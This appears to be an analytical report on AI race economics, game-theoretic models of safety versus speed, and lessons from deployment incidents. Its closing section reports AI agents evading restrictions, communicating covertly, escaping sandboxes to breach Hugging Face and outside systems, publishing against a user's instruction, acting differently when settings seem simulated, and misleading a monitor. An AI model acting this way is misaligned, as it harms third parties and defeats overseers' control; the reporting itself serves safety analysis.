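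Investor money is a simpler explanation for sales below cost. A well-funded developer can subsidize customers, hoping they will stay out of habit, as many people paid to try Bing did. This is also an investment in future profit, but the developer gains customers rather than know-how. The subsidy could work even if the model learned nothing from its users, and it would fail if customers could switch easily, however much the developer had learned.

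Falling costs can let a developer lower its prices without selling at a loss. At recent rates of progress in algorithms and chips, a developer could cut the price of a given level of performance by about 78% in a year and keep the same percentage margin. OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna could reflect lower costs, a thinner margin or both.

Ordinary competition probably accounts for some of the rest, including the sudden drop in prices when DeepSeek entered the market. When a cheaper substitute appears, a seller with a high margin will cut its price to keep customers. A hosting company with idle chips may accept any price that covers its electricity, since it has already paid for the chips.

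AI developers' low prices could be explained by the value of customers' data for training, subsidies to win loyal customers, falling costs or ordinary competition. Comparing customers who let a developer train on their data with those who refuse, as many businesses do, would help separate these explanations. Both groups give the developer experience in running the service, but only the first helps train the next model. If that training data were an important reason for low prices, developers should offer the first group a noticeable discount for the same service. Under the other explanations, they would have no reason to do so.

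## When does competition lead developers to hurry dangerous capabilities?

In most models of AI races, developers hurry when being first is worth a lot and each developer bears only part of the danger it creates. The models differ on whether extra competitors make this worse and whether a large enough danger would restrain everyone. Those that include danger mostly leave out learning by doing. Adding it would probably strengthen the incentive to hurry, but only slightly if, as the evidence suggests, AI developers learn little from serving users and keep little of what they learn to themselves.

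### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the usual starting point. It models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

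A team's "enmity", e, is how much it minds losing to a rival. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0, whoever caused it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also uses these payoffs.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to s − Δ. This changes its expected payoff from s(1 − e) to s − Δ, which is an improvement whenever s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore limits its safety to Δ/e so that the runner-up doesn't gain by overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Reducing enmity to 0.25 with the same lead raises safety to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster to 20%.

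Knowledge of rivals' progress makes this race more dangerous. For two teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model implies these average chances of disaster:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |

When teams can see that they are nearly level, the leader has to give up almost all its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams has a similar effect because it narrows the typical gap between the top two. With full knowledge and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

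Information about rivals can also reduce risk. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites work in which a team invests too much in capability when it overestimates its rival, and other work in which a team gives up when it learns it is far behind.

In the 2016 model, only the winner's precautions matter. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, instead assumes that every developer has a working product and that the least cautious one determines the risk for everyone. A developer that is more careful than some rival then weakens its competitive position without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all developers loosen their restrictions to the same level. How loose that level can be depends on the developer that values winning most.

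The incentive for that developer to loosen its restrictions a little further is proportional to

α · π · (N − 1) / (N · (N + π))

where N is the number of developers, π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly the contest rewards a less restricted system. If α is high enough, all of them drop their restrictions entirely, even if π is tiny. But extra competitors can help. With π = 0.1, the incentive is about a third weaker with five developers than with two, because one developer's small step makes less difference to who wins.

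### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the risk of a catastrophe, however severe, would not make everyone stop if all developers would suffer it equally. In a simplified version of the argument, let W be the value of winning, p the chance of catastrophe and D the harm it would do to each developer. A developer that deploys first expects (1 − p)W − pD. If it lets a rival deploy instead, it expects −pD. The difference is (1 − p)W, which does not depend on D.

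With W = 10, p = 30% and D = 100, deploying is worth −23 and waiting is worth −30, so both developers rush to deploy something that each expects to be harmful. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region" and finds that it grows with the size of the catastrophe.

The result assumes that if one developer waits, its rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. If one developer's restraint lowered that chance from 30% to 20%, waiting would be worth −20, which is better than deploying. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In that model, players choose before the race begins, when restraint can still prevent it. The two models differ mainly in whether a single firm can still change the outcome.

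Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how firms come to race toward something they expect to be harmful. The firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When the industry splits into more firms, more of its resources go into speed.

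In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but firms race anyway. In an article by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part in the race, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

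The effect of giving each firm more resources, such as chips, also depends on whether the number of firms is above the cutoff. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they can also lower the risk of doom, because firms spend some of them on safety, but above the cutoff they raise that risk. Restricting chips could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry and help in a fragmented one. According to the article, a firm can sometimes make everyone safer by credibly committing to go slowly, because its competitors then slow down too.

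### When restraint can last

In all these models, firms make one big choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms adjust their speed continuously and respond to each other. Each firm's speed is between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of all its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. Both firms then face a hazard λ, the probability per unit of time of a disaster that ends all their profits.

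A firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. If both firms advance together, profits grow at α − β times their speed. Let r be the discount rate, and suppose that both start level at the safety threshold and that the hazard is constant above it. Relative to current profit, the two joint strategies are worth:

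pacing along the threshold forever: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing forever: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, the cutoff is a hazard rate of 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year if time is measured in years. Below this cutoff, both firms prefer to race even if they could agree to slow down, because they count only their own lost profits. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same condition applies to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

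Firms may still race when the hazard is above the cutoff, because racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 if α = 0.5. Between 0.1 and 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A leader that slows down gives up its lead. In return it gains a safe future if the other firm will also slow down after catching up, but only a short safe interval if not. Above 0.25, the leader gains from slowing down temporarily even if its rival never slows down.

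Restraint is easier when safety progresses faster, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. At g = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.10. Firms that have fallen far behind on safety have a harder time holding back. Their systems are already above the threshold and stay dangerous during a pause, so these firms may lose more than they gain by waiting for safety to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models in secret and reveal them only when they deploy them, after a lag of L years. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then race for L years and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. With α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 30% a year and a constant hazard, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

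| Yearly hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 55 months |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is only moderately above the cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator embedded in the company.

In Armstrong's 2016 model, by contrast, knowing rivals' capabilities increased the danger, because teams choose their level of safety only once and a team that sees a close rival can only cut its precautions. When firms meet repeatedly, a firm that sees a rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response can deter the rival from speeding up. AI developers release models every few months and can change course between releases, so the continuous version seems closer to their situation, though a final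 sprint to a decisive breakthrough would be closer to Armstrong's model.

### How much faster is a race?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the difference between racing and cooperating. His model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a constant share of its computation for capability research, and 5% goes to safety research. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous.

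A lab accepts another month of delay if the delay reduces total hazard by enough. The required reduction is

under a common rule: r

for a racing lab: N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, N the number of labs, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the commercial prize's share of the industry's value. A racing lab needs a larger reduction in hazard to justify delay, because it counts only its own share of the hazard it adds and loses ground in the contest for the prize by waiting. With Gan's values, a month of delay is justified under a rule common to all labs if it reduces hazard by 0.25 percentage points, while a racing lab would need a reduction of about 8.3 points.

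The table shows what happens without one or both of these forces. The 37 months in the third row come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to his research share.

| Situation | Share of computation for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs ignore the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Labs compete but count all the hazard from their own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
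| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it after labs have begun to count the full hazard closes only 39%, because those labs have already slowed down. The average of the two is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the hazard that labs impose on each other accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

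These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs Gan took from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He then chose κ to make labs in his model race at that speed, so the model can't show that real labs would. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed behaviour.

The 69-month figure depends heavily on how quickly safety knowledge accumulates. In Gan's baseline, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64%. Without this learning, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow development. The common rule also nearly halts capability research. If it could delay arrival by at most 12 months, takeoff would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

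Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs adopts the 0.06% share, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment, but in Gan's example the effect is modest.

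Full openness slows the labs to the same pace as a common rule. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead. Each lab's research also advances everyone's models, so a lab that speeds up brings forward both progress and danger for the whole industry, and it weighs the two as the industry would. Gan notes that real openness falls short of this. Publication takes time, labs keep some research private, and findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

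Labs race harder when there are more of them in Gan's model, as do firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but developers become more careful in Polborn's. The results differ because the models hold different things fixed. In Gan's baseline, adding a lab leaves the industry's total hazard unchanged at a given research share, so each lab takes a smaller part of that hazard into account. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations. The case for limiting total risk by keeping the number of developers small is therefore stronger than Polborn's result alone would suggest, but it is uncertain whether having fewer developers would make each one more careful.

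### Releasing early and falling behind

A race can also lead firms to release a finished system too soon. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a possibly unsafe AI now or test it first and release it later. In the model, a firm that releases before its rival gets a larger share of the later market.

Suppose two firms can each release a product early, at an expected loss of 2, or wait. There is an 80% chance that both products prove safe, in which case the later market is worth 10. Firms that release at the same time get 5 each, but a firm that releases early alone gets 8 and its rival gets 2. Whatever its rival does, a firm raises its expected later profit by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if it releases early, which exceeds the expected loss of 2. Both firms therefore release early, and each ends up 2 worse off than if both had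 waited. If the chance that both products are safe were 60%, the gain would be 1.8 and both firms would wait.

Firms are more likely to release too early when their technologies are similar. If two AI systems share the same strengths and flaws, they are more likely to both be safe, and the first mover's advantage over its rival matters only when both are safe. Choi and colleagues also find cases in which firms release too late, because each hopes to learn from the other's release.

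Experimental evidence on AI races is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported on pairs of people who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it raised their own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

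The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People made unsafe choices about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had made one.

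The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices after a round in which both had played safe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions (p = 0.048 against p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimate has the opposite sign. The experiment kept competition constant, so it can't show whether competition causes unsafe choices. Each player risked only a private setback, whereas the models concern a disaster that everyone shares.

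### What learning by doing would add

The race models include some kinds of accumulation, but they seldom let a developer learn from serving users. The clearest exception is *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND that models two competing economies. In the model, better AI leads to wider deployment, the leader learns from deployment how to improve its AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Depending on the strength of these links, a small lead either fades as technology spreads or grows until the follower can't recover. However, the model assumes that everyone can deploy AI reliably, and it leaves out misuse and loss of control.

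| Model | Shared danger | Learning by doing |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes | No. Capability adds up, but developing more of it gets no easier |
| Gan | Yes | No. Better models speed up research, but serving customers teaches nothing |
| Choi and colleagues | Yes | Only as one reason for an assumed first-mover advantage |
| Sytsma | No | Yes, from deployment |

We therefore have to infer how learning affects a dangerous race by changing the models' inputs. The most direct change is to make a lead more valuable. If a leader also gains private experience, its profit rises more with its own progress and falls more with its rival's. In the example for Fudenberg and Koh's model, suppose α rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and β from 0.3 to 0.4. Joint pacing still becomes preferable to joint racing at a hazard of 0.1, because α − β has not changed. But racing now remains an equilibrium up to a hazard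 of 0.30 instead of 0.25. At a hazard of 0.15, the longest lag at which pacing can survive falls from 22 months to 15. Private learning would thus leave firms just as willing to accept a joint agreement but less likely to keep it.

Learning also gives labs a reason not to delay. Suppose a lab that delays by a month loses a fraction ℓ of what it has at stake, because it misses out on experience. In Gan's formula, the hazard reduction that a racing lab requires then rises by N·ℓ. At the 2% learning rate implied by the prices of existing AI models, and with use growing 8.6-fold a year, a month of experience lowers the cost of serving users by about 0.5%. If ℓ were also 0.5%, the required reduction would rise from about 8.3 to 9.8 percentage points, a small change for a lab that is already racing. Under a common rule, if all the labs lost experience together, the requirement would triple from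 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points, so the industry as a whole would choose somewhat less delay.

Spillovers work in the opposite direction. If rivals quickly pick up a fraction s of what the leader learns, the contest part of Gan's formula is multiplied by roughly 1 − s. At the spillover rate of about 0.3 for memory chips, the required reduction would fall from 8.3 to 6.0. At 0.9, which may be closer to the rate for published AI methods, it would be 1.5. But spillovers can also add to the danger directly, because a leader's advance in hacking, for example, would reach more developers sooner. If those developers are less careful than the leader, the weaker incentive to lead does not make the industry safer.

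If learning is strong and stays private, distant followers may give up, as in the patent races that inspired many of these models. The remaining developers could then be more cautious. In the 2016 model, a leader takes full precautions if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Competition would be most intense early on, when the gap is still small, and Sytsma likewise finds that a follower's countermeasures work best then.

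The late entry of DeepSeek and xAI suggests that competitors are not close to giving up. Weak private learning and strong spillovers make it cheap to stay in the race, so competitors are less likely to drop out. Under the same conditions, a developer also loses less from each month of delay.

Learning by doing gives developers a reason to serve users, but not always a reason to develop dangerous capabilities. A developer could gain experience from customer support or translation while holding back a model that is unusually good at hacking. Developers have a reason to do both when a skill that users want also makes a model more dangerous. Programming is the most likely case, because it attracts many paying users, provides clear feedback and helps a model find and exploit software flaws.

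### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy on developing more capable models and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the 2016 model's prediction that a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. It is also consistent with Gan's finding that one lab's restraint achieves little. Both explanations could hold even if Anthropic did not fear losing experience, since losing customers or its place in research would be reason enough.

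Later that year, people across the industry called for a slower pace. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, leaders of other AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced support.

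A company can sincerely want a common rule and still race without one. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that companies may call for industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics suspect that established companies instead want regulation to protect them from new competitors. The companies' statements are consistent with both interpretations. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, public support for a common rule could make a difference at intermediate levels of danger, where firms pace development only if they expect others to do so. At lower levels, each firm would still gain by racing.

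On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Gan points out that it is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In his model, it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

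Audits could still reduce risk by leading companies to do more safety research. If every lab in Gan's model spent 25% of its computation on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computation, which would offset some of the benefit. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4%.

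The auditors might also make it harder to race in secret, since they would see models before the public does. But this would deter a company only if its rivals found out in time to respond. The accord does not require the companies to publish audit results, so it may do little to shorten the delay before rivals find out, which is what makes secret racing attractive.

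## Is safety also learned by deploying?

Developers learn about harms from real use, and some failures don't appear in any test they run beforehand. This is a reason for a limited, closely monitored release more than a fast and wide one, because total accidents can keep rising even as each use becomes safer. The most serious lessons of 2026 came from internal testing, and developers often recognized them weeks or months late.

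### OpenAI's case for early release

OpenAI calls its policy of releasing a series of models and learning from each one "iterative deployment". *How we think about safety and alignment* says that OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, earlier systems would teach little about the dangers of AGI, and a developer could only practise by treating those systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld GPT-2. The company now expects AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it tries to make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

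An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, adds that gradual release gives people and governments time to adapt "while the stakes are relatively low". This can help even if the developer learns nothing, but only if governments use the time.

The argument that safety is learned by deploying depends on how closely each model resembles the next. A model that works alone for days, for example, can fail in ways that a chatbot cannot. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

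According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the burden of proof in the company's position, which he argued favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If some harms appear only in use, a developer will rarely have such evidence before release.

### When learning justifies faster adoption

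Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, works out when the need to learn justifies using AI sooner. A social planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ the technology is harmful and also does damage d, which is larger than b. If it is harmful, the chance of detecting the harm in the first period equals that period's adoption as a share of full adoption, so the planner can't learn about the harm in that period without adopting some AI.

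Suppose first that the planner can withdraw the technology. Full adoption in the first period is worth b − μd and reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. The planner continues only if it is safe, which adds δ(1 − μ)b, where δ is the weight on the second period. Adoption is worthwhile if

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the planner should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below 39%. Without learning, the cutoff would be b/d, or 25%. A planner may therefore adopt AI to find out whether it is safe, despite expecting a loss in the first period.

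If adoption is irreversible, the planner must also bear whatever harm the first period reveals. The table shows the best level of first-period adoption for the same values. It uses Gans's payoffs directly because some formulas in his draft do not match them.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning possible | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
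| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 28% | None | Full | 42% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

When adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimist more cautious, and a mild pessimist tries the technology on a small scale. The case for adopting the technology at full speed depends on being able to withdraw it.

Gans's assumption about noticing harm also favours wide adoption. In his model, a trial covering 1% of potential use has only a 1% chance of revealing a problem. But if a failure occurs once in every 10,000 uses, a trial of 30,000 uses has a 95% chance of revealing it. That is a tiny share of a popular model's traffic. A failure that occurs once in 10 million uses would take 30 million uses to detect with the same probability. Mass use is therefore needed only to find rare failures.

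Some harms don't exist on a small scale. Gans gives the example of schools, where a laboratory study could show that AI makes assessment harder but not how students and teachers would adapt over several years.

### When waiting also teaches

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about a new technology's risks as time passes, however little anyone uses it. Society initially suspects that the technology might cause a disaster, and becomes less suspicious the longer none occurs. If a disaster does occur, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back.

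In their example, the technology starts with a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later, reaching every industry after about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, full adoption under the best policy takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

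These decades depend on values that Acemoglu and Lensman chose for illustration. They concede that early adoption might help society learn or might increase the risk, and they suggest studying experiments in a few industries.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models similar learning in a race between two states. Each state's technical knowledge can rise from level 1 to level 3, with a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period, whether or not the state deploys anything. A state that deploys a powerful version of the technology before understanding it well is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. Once a state reaches level 3, it can no longer cause a disaster.

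In their numerical example, the chance of moving up is 25% per period, so a state at level 1 needs eight periods on average to master the technology. Waiting until then would remove the danger, but a rival might deploy first. The more a state minds losing, the more willing it is to deploy before it is ready. Here a state learns nothing from deploying early and does so only to try to win.

The models differ on safety in the same way that Wright's law and a time trend differ on cost. Holding back deployment delays learning about safety if that learning comes from use, but if it comes from research and time, holding back lets developers learn before they expose anyone to the risk. AI developers learn in both ways, so whether holding back helps depends on the type of failure.

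### Safer use, more accidents

Suppose that safety follows an experience curve, so that the number of accidents per use falls with cumulative use N:

accidents per use = a · N^(−β)

Adding these up over all uses so far gives

total accidents = a · N^(1−β) / (1 − β)

for β below 1. The total grows as N^(1−β), so it keeps rising however much each use improves. With β = 0.32, which corresponds to a learning rate of 20%, ten times the use cuts the accident rate to 48% of its earlier level but multiplies total accidents by 4.8.

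If use grows at a constant rate, accidents per year also grow as N^(1−β). Accidents per year would rise 4.3-fold each year at the 8.6-fold yearly growth in tokens estimated earlier for language models. They would stay level only if β = 1, a learning rate of 50%. That is above the usual range for costs, though nobody has measured the rate for AI accidents. If accidents also become more severe as models improve, learning has to be even faster to keep yearly harm from growing.

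Under this formula, deploying earlier has no benefit. The total number of accidents depends only on the amount of use, so the same accidents happen sooner. If research also makes each use safer over time, deploying earlier causes more accidents in total.

The stronger argument for early release is that developers can make their mistakes with weak models before strong ones exist. Suppose people will use a powerful model 10 million times. If they first use a weaker model 10 million times and all of that experience carries over, the powerful model causes 40% fewer accidents. If half carries over, the reduction is 31%, and if none does, there is no reduction.

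If all the experience with the weaker model carries over to the powerful one, early use adds about 2.5 accidents with the weaker model for each one it prevents with the powerful model. On safety grounds alone, early use is worthwhile only if an accident with the powerful model does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as one with the weaker model. That may well be true of an AI that can attack computer networks, but if the powerful model fails in new ways, developers learn little from the early accidents.

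### What airlines and reactors learned

People learn from an accident only if they notice it, trace its cause and survive it. The lesson helps only if the next system resembles the one that failed.

Commercial aviation meets these conditions unusually well. Nobody overlooks an airliner crash, flight recorders help investigators find the cause, and the rest of the industry can act on the findings after even the worst crash. Airlines also fly the same types of aircraft for decades.

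Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. If cumulative boardings grew about twentyfold between those periods, as annual traffic figures roughly suggest, β is about 1.2. This is steep enough for deaths to fall while traffic grows. About 500 million boardings a year at the earlier rate meant about 1,400 deaths, while 4.5 billion at the later rate would mean about 330.

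Engines, radar and warning systems improved over the same decades and may explain some of this improvement. By Sahal's identity, any steady progress would look like learning from experience, whether or not flying caused it. Even in aviation, knowledge improves safety only when someone acts on it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, suspicion soon fell on one of its automatic control systems, but most of the world's regulators grounded the aircraft only after a second crash in March 2019, which brought the death toll to 346.

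Nuclear power has had far fewer severe accidents to learn from. Of the three best-known, Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986) happened within the first 4,000 or so reactor-years of commercial operation, and Fukushima (2011) happened in the roughly 16,000 since. This pattern suggests learning only weakly, because even if the accident rate had never changed, there would be a 10% chance of at least two of the three falling in the first fifth of the record.

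Smaller incidents provide more data. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette found that the rate of costly accidents per reactor fell after the 1970s and dropped markedly after Chernobyl. They also found that after Three Mile Island, moderate losses became rarer while the most extreme losses became more prominent. An industry can get better at preventing ordinary accidents without reducing the risk of the worst ones as much.

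Near misses can provide some of the safety lessons that would otherwise come from disasters, if others pay attention to them. A storm in 1999 flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. French operators strengthened their flood defences, but Fukushima was still poorly protected against flooding 12 years later.

### What the incidents of 2026 taught

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the best recent example of iterative deployment working as intended. OpenAI let a few of its staff use a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. The model kept working where earlier models had stopped, and it sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task. Existing tests had missed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor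 that follows a whole sequence of actions.

When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. This lesson came from a small group whose use OpenAI could watch and stop, not from public release.

Even this trial was not fully reversible. The model had published a technical result on a public website, although its user had told it to report only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the result, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it. The disclosure did little harm, but a dangerous method would have been just as hard to take back.

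OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents entered Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability. They were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

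The first warning signs appeared on 12 May, when agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another. Later that month, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these signs were. They repaired the affected system and testing resumed. By 8 July, the agents had found new ways out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

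Tracing the attack took longer than noticing it. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some compromised credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

Anthropic's failures went unnoticed for even longer. Its assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office notes that one incident from April went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic did not find another incident, from January, until August.

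Safeguards can also fail without producing any visible accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in the company's protection against help with biological weapons that lasted eleven months. Here are these cases beside OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update:

| Failure | Began | Approximate time until the developer recognized or ended it |
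|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users | April 2025 | 4 days |
| OpenAI's agents communicate and get online | May 2026 | 10 weeks |
| Claude enters outside systems | April 2026 | 3 months |
| Claude enters outside systems, earlier case | January 2026 | 7 months |
| Gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters | May 2025 | 11 months |

People recognized the failure fastest in the one case where millions could see it, which supports the argument for public release. But that failure was flattery, which is easy to see and easy to reverse. The slower cases contradict the assumption, shared by Gans and by Acemoglu and Lensman, that a period without bad news is a reason for greater confidence. For months, Anthropic had no bad news because nobody had searched the records properly.

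Much of the lesson could already have been learned from those records. OpenAI's later analysis found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. It also found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. A deliberate test with impossible tasks and closer monitoring might have revealed the danger without exposing another company to it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

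Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real, but it has since built one. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

That drop is weak evidence of learning. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet. Anthropic also found that one new type of monitor would have missed the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's blocking monitors, however, reliably caught such behaviour.

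Outsiders can check only part of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine only one week, 7–13 July, of a process that began in May. Anthropic has given METR broader access for its own investigation.
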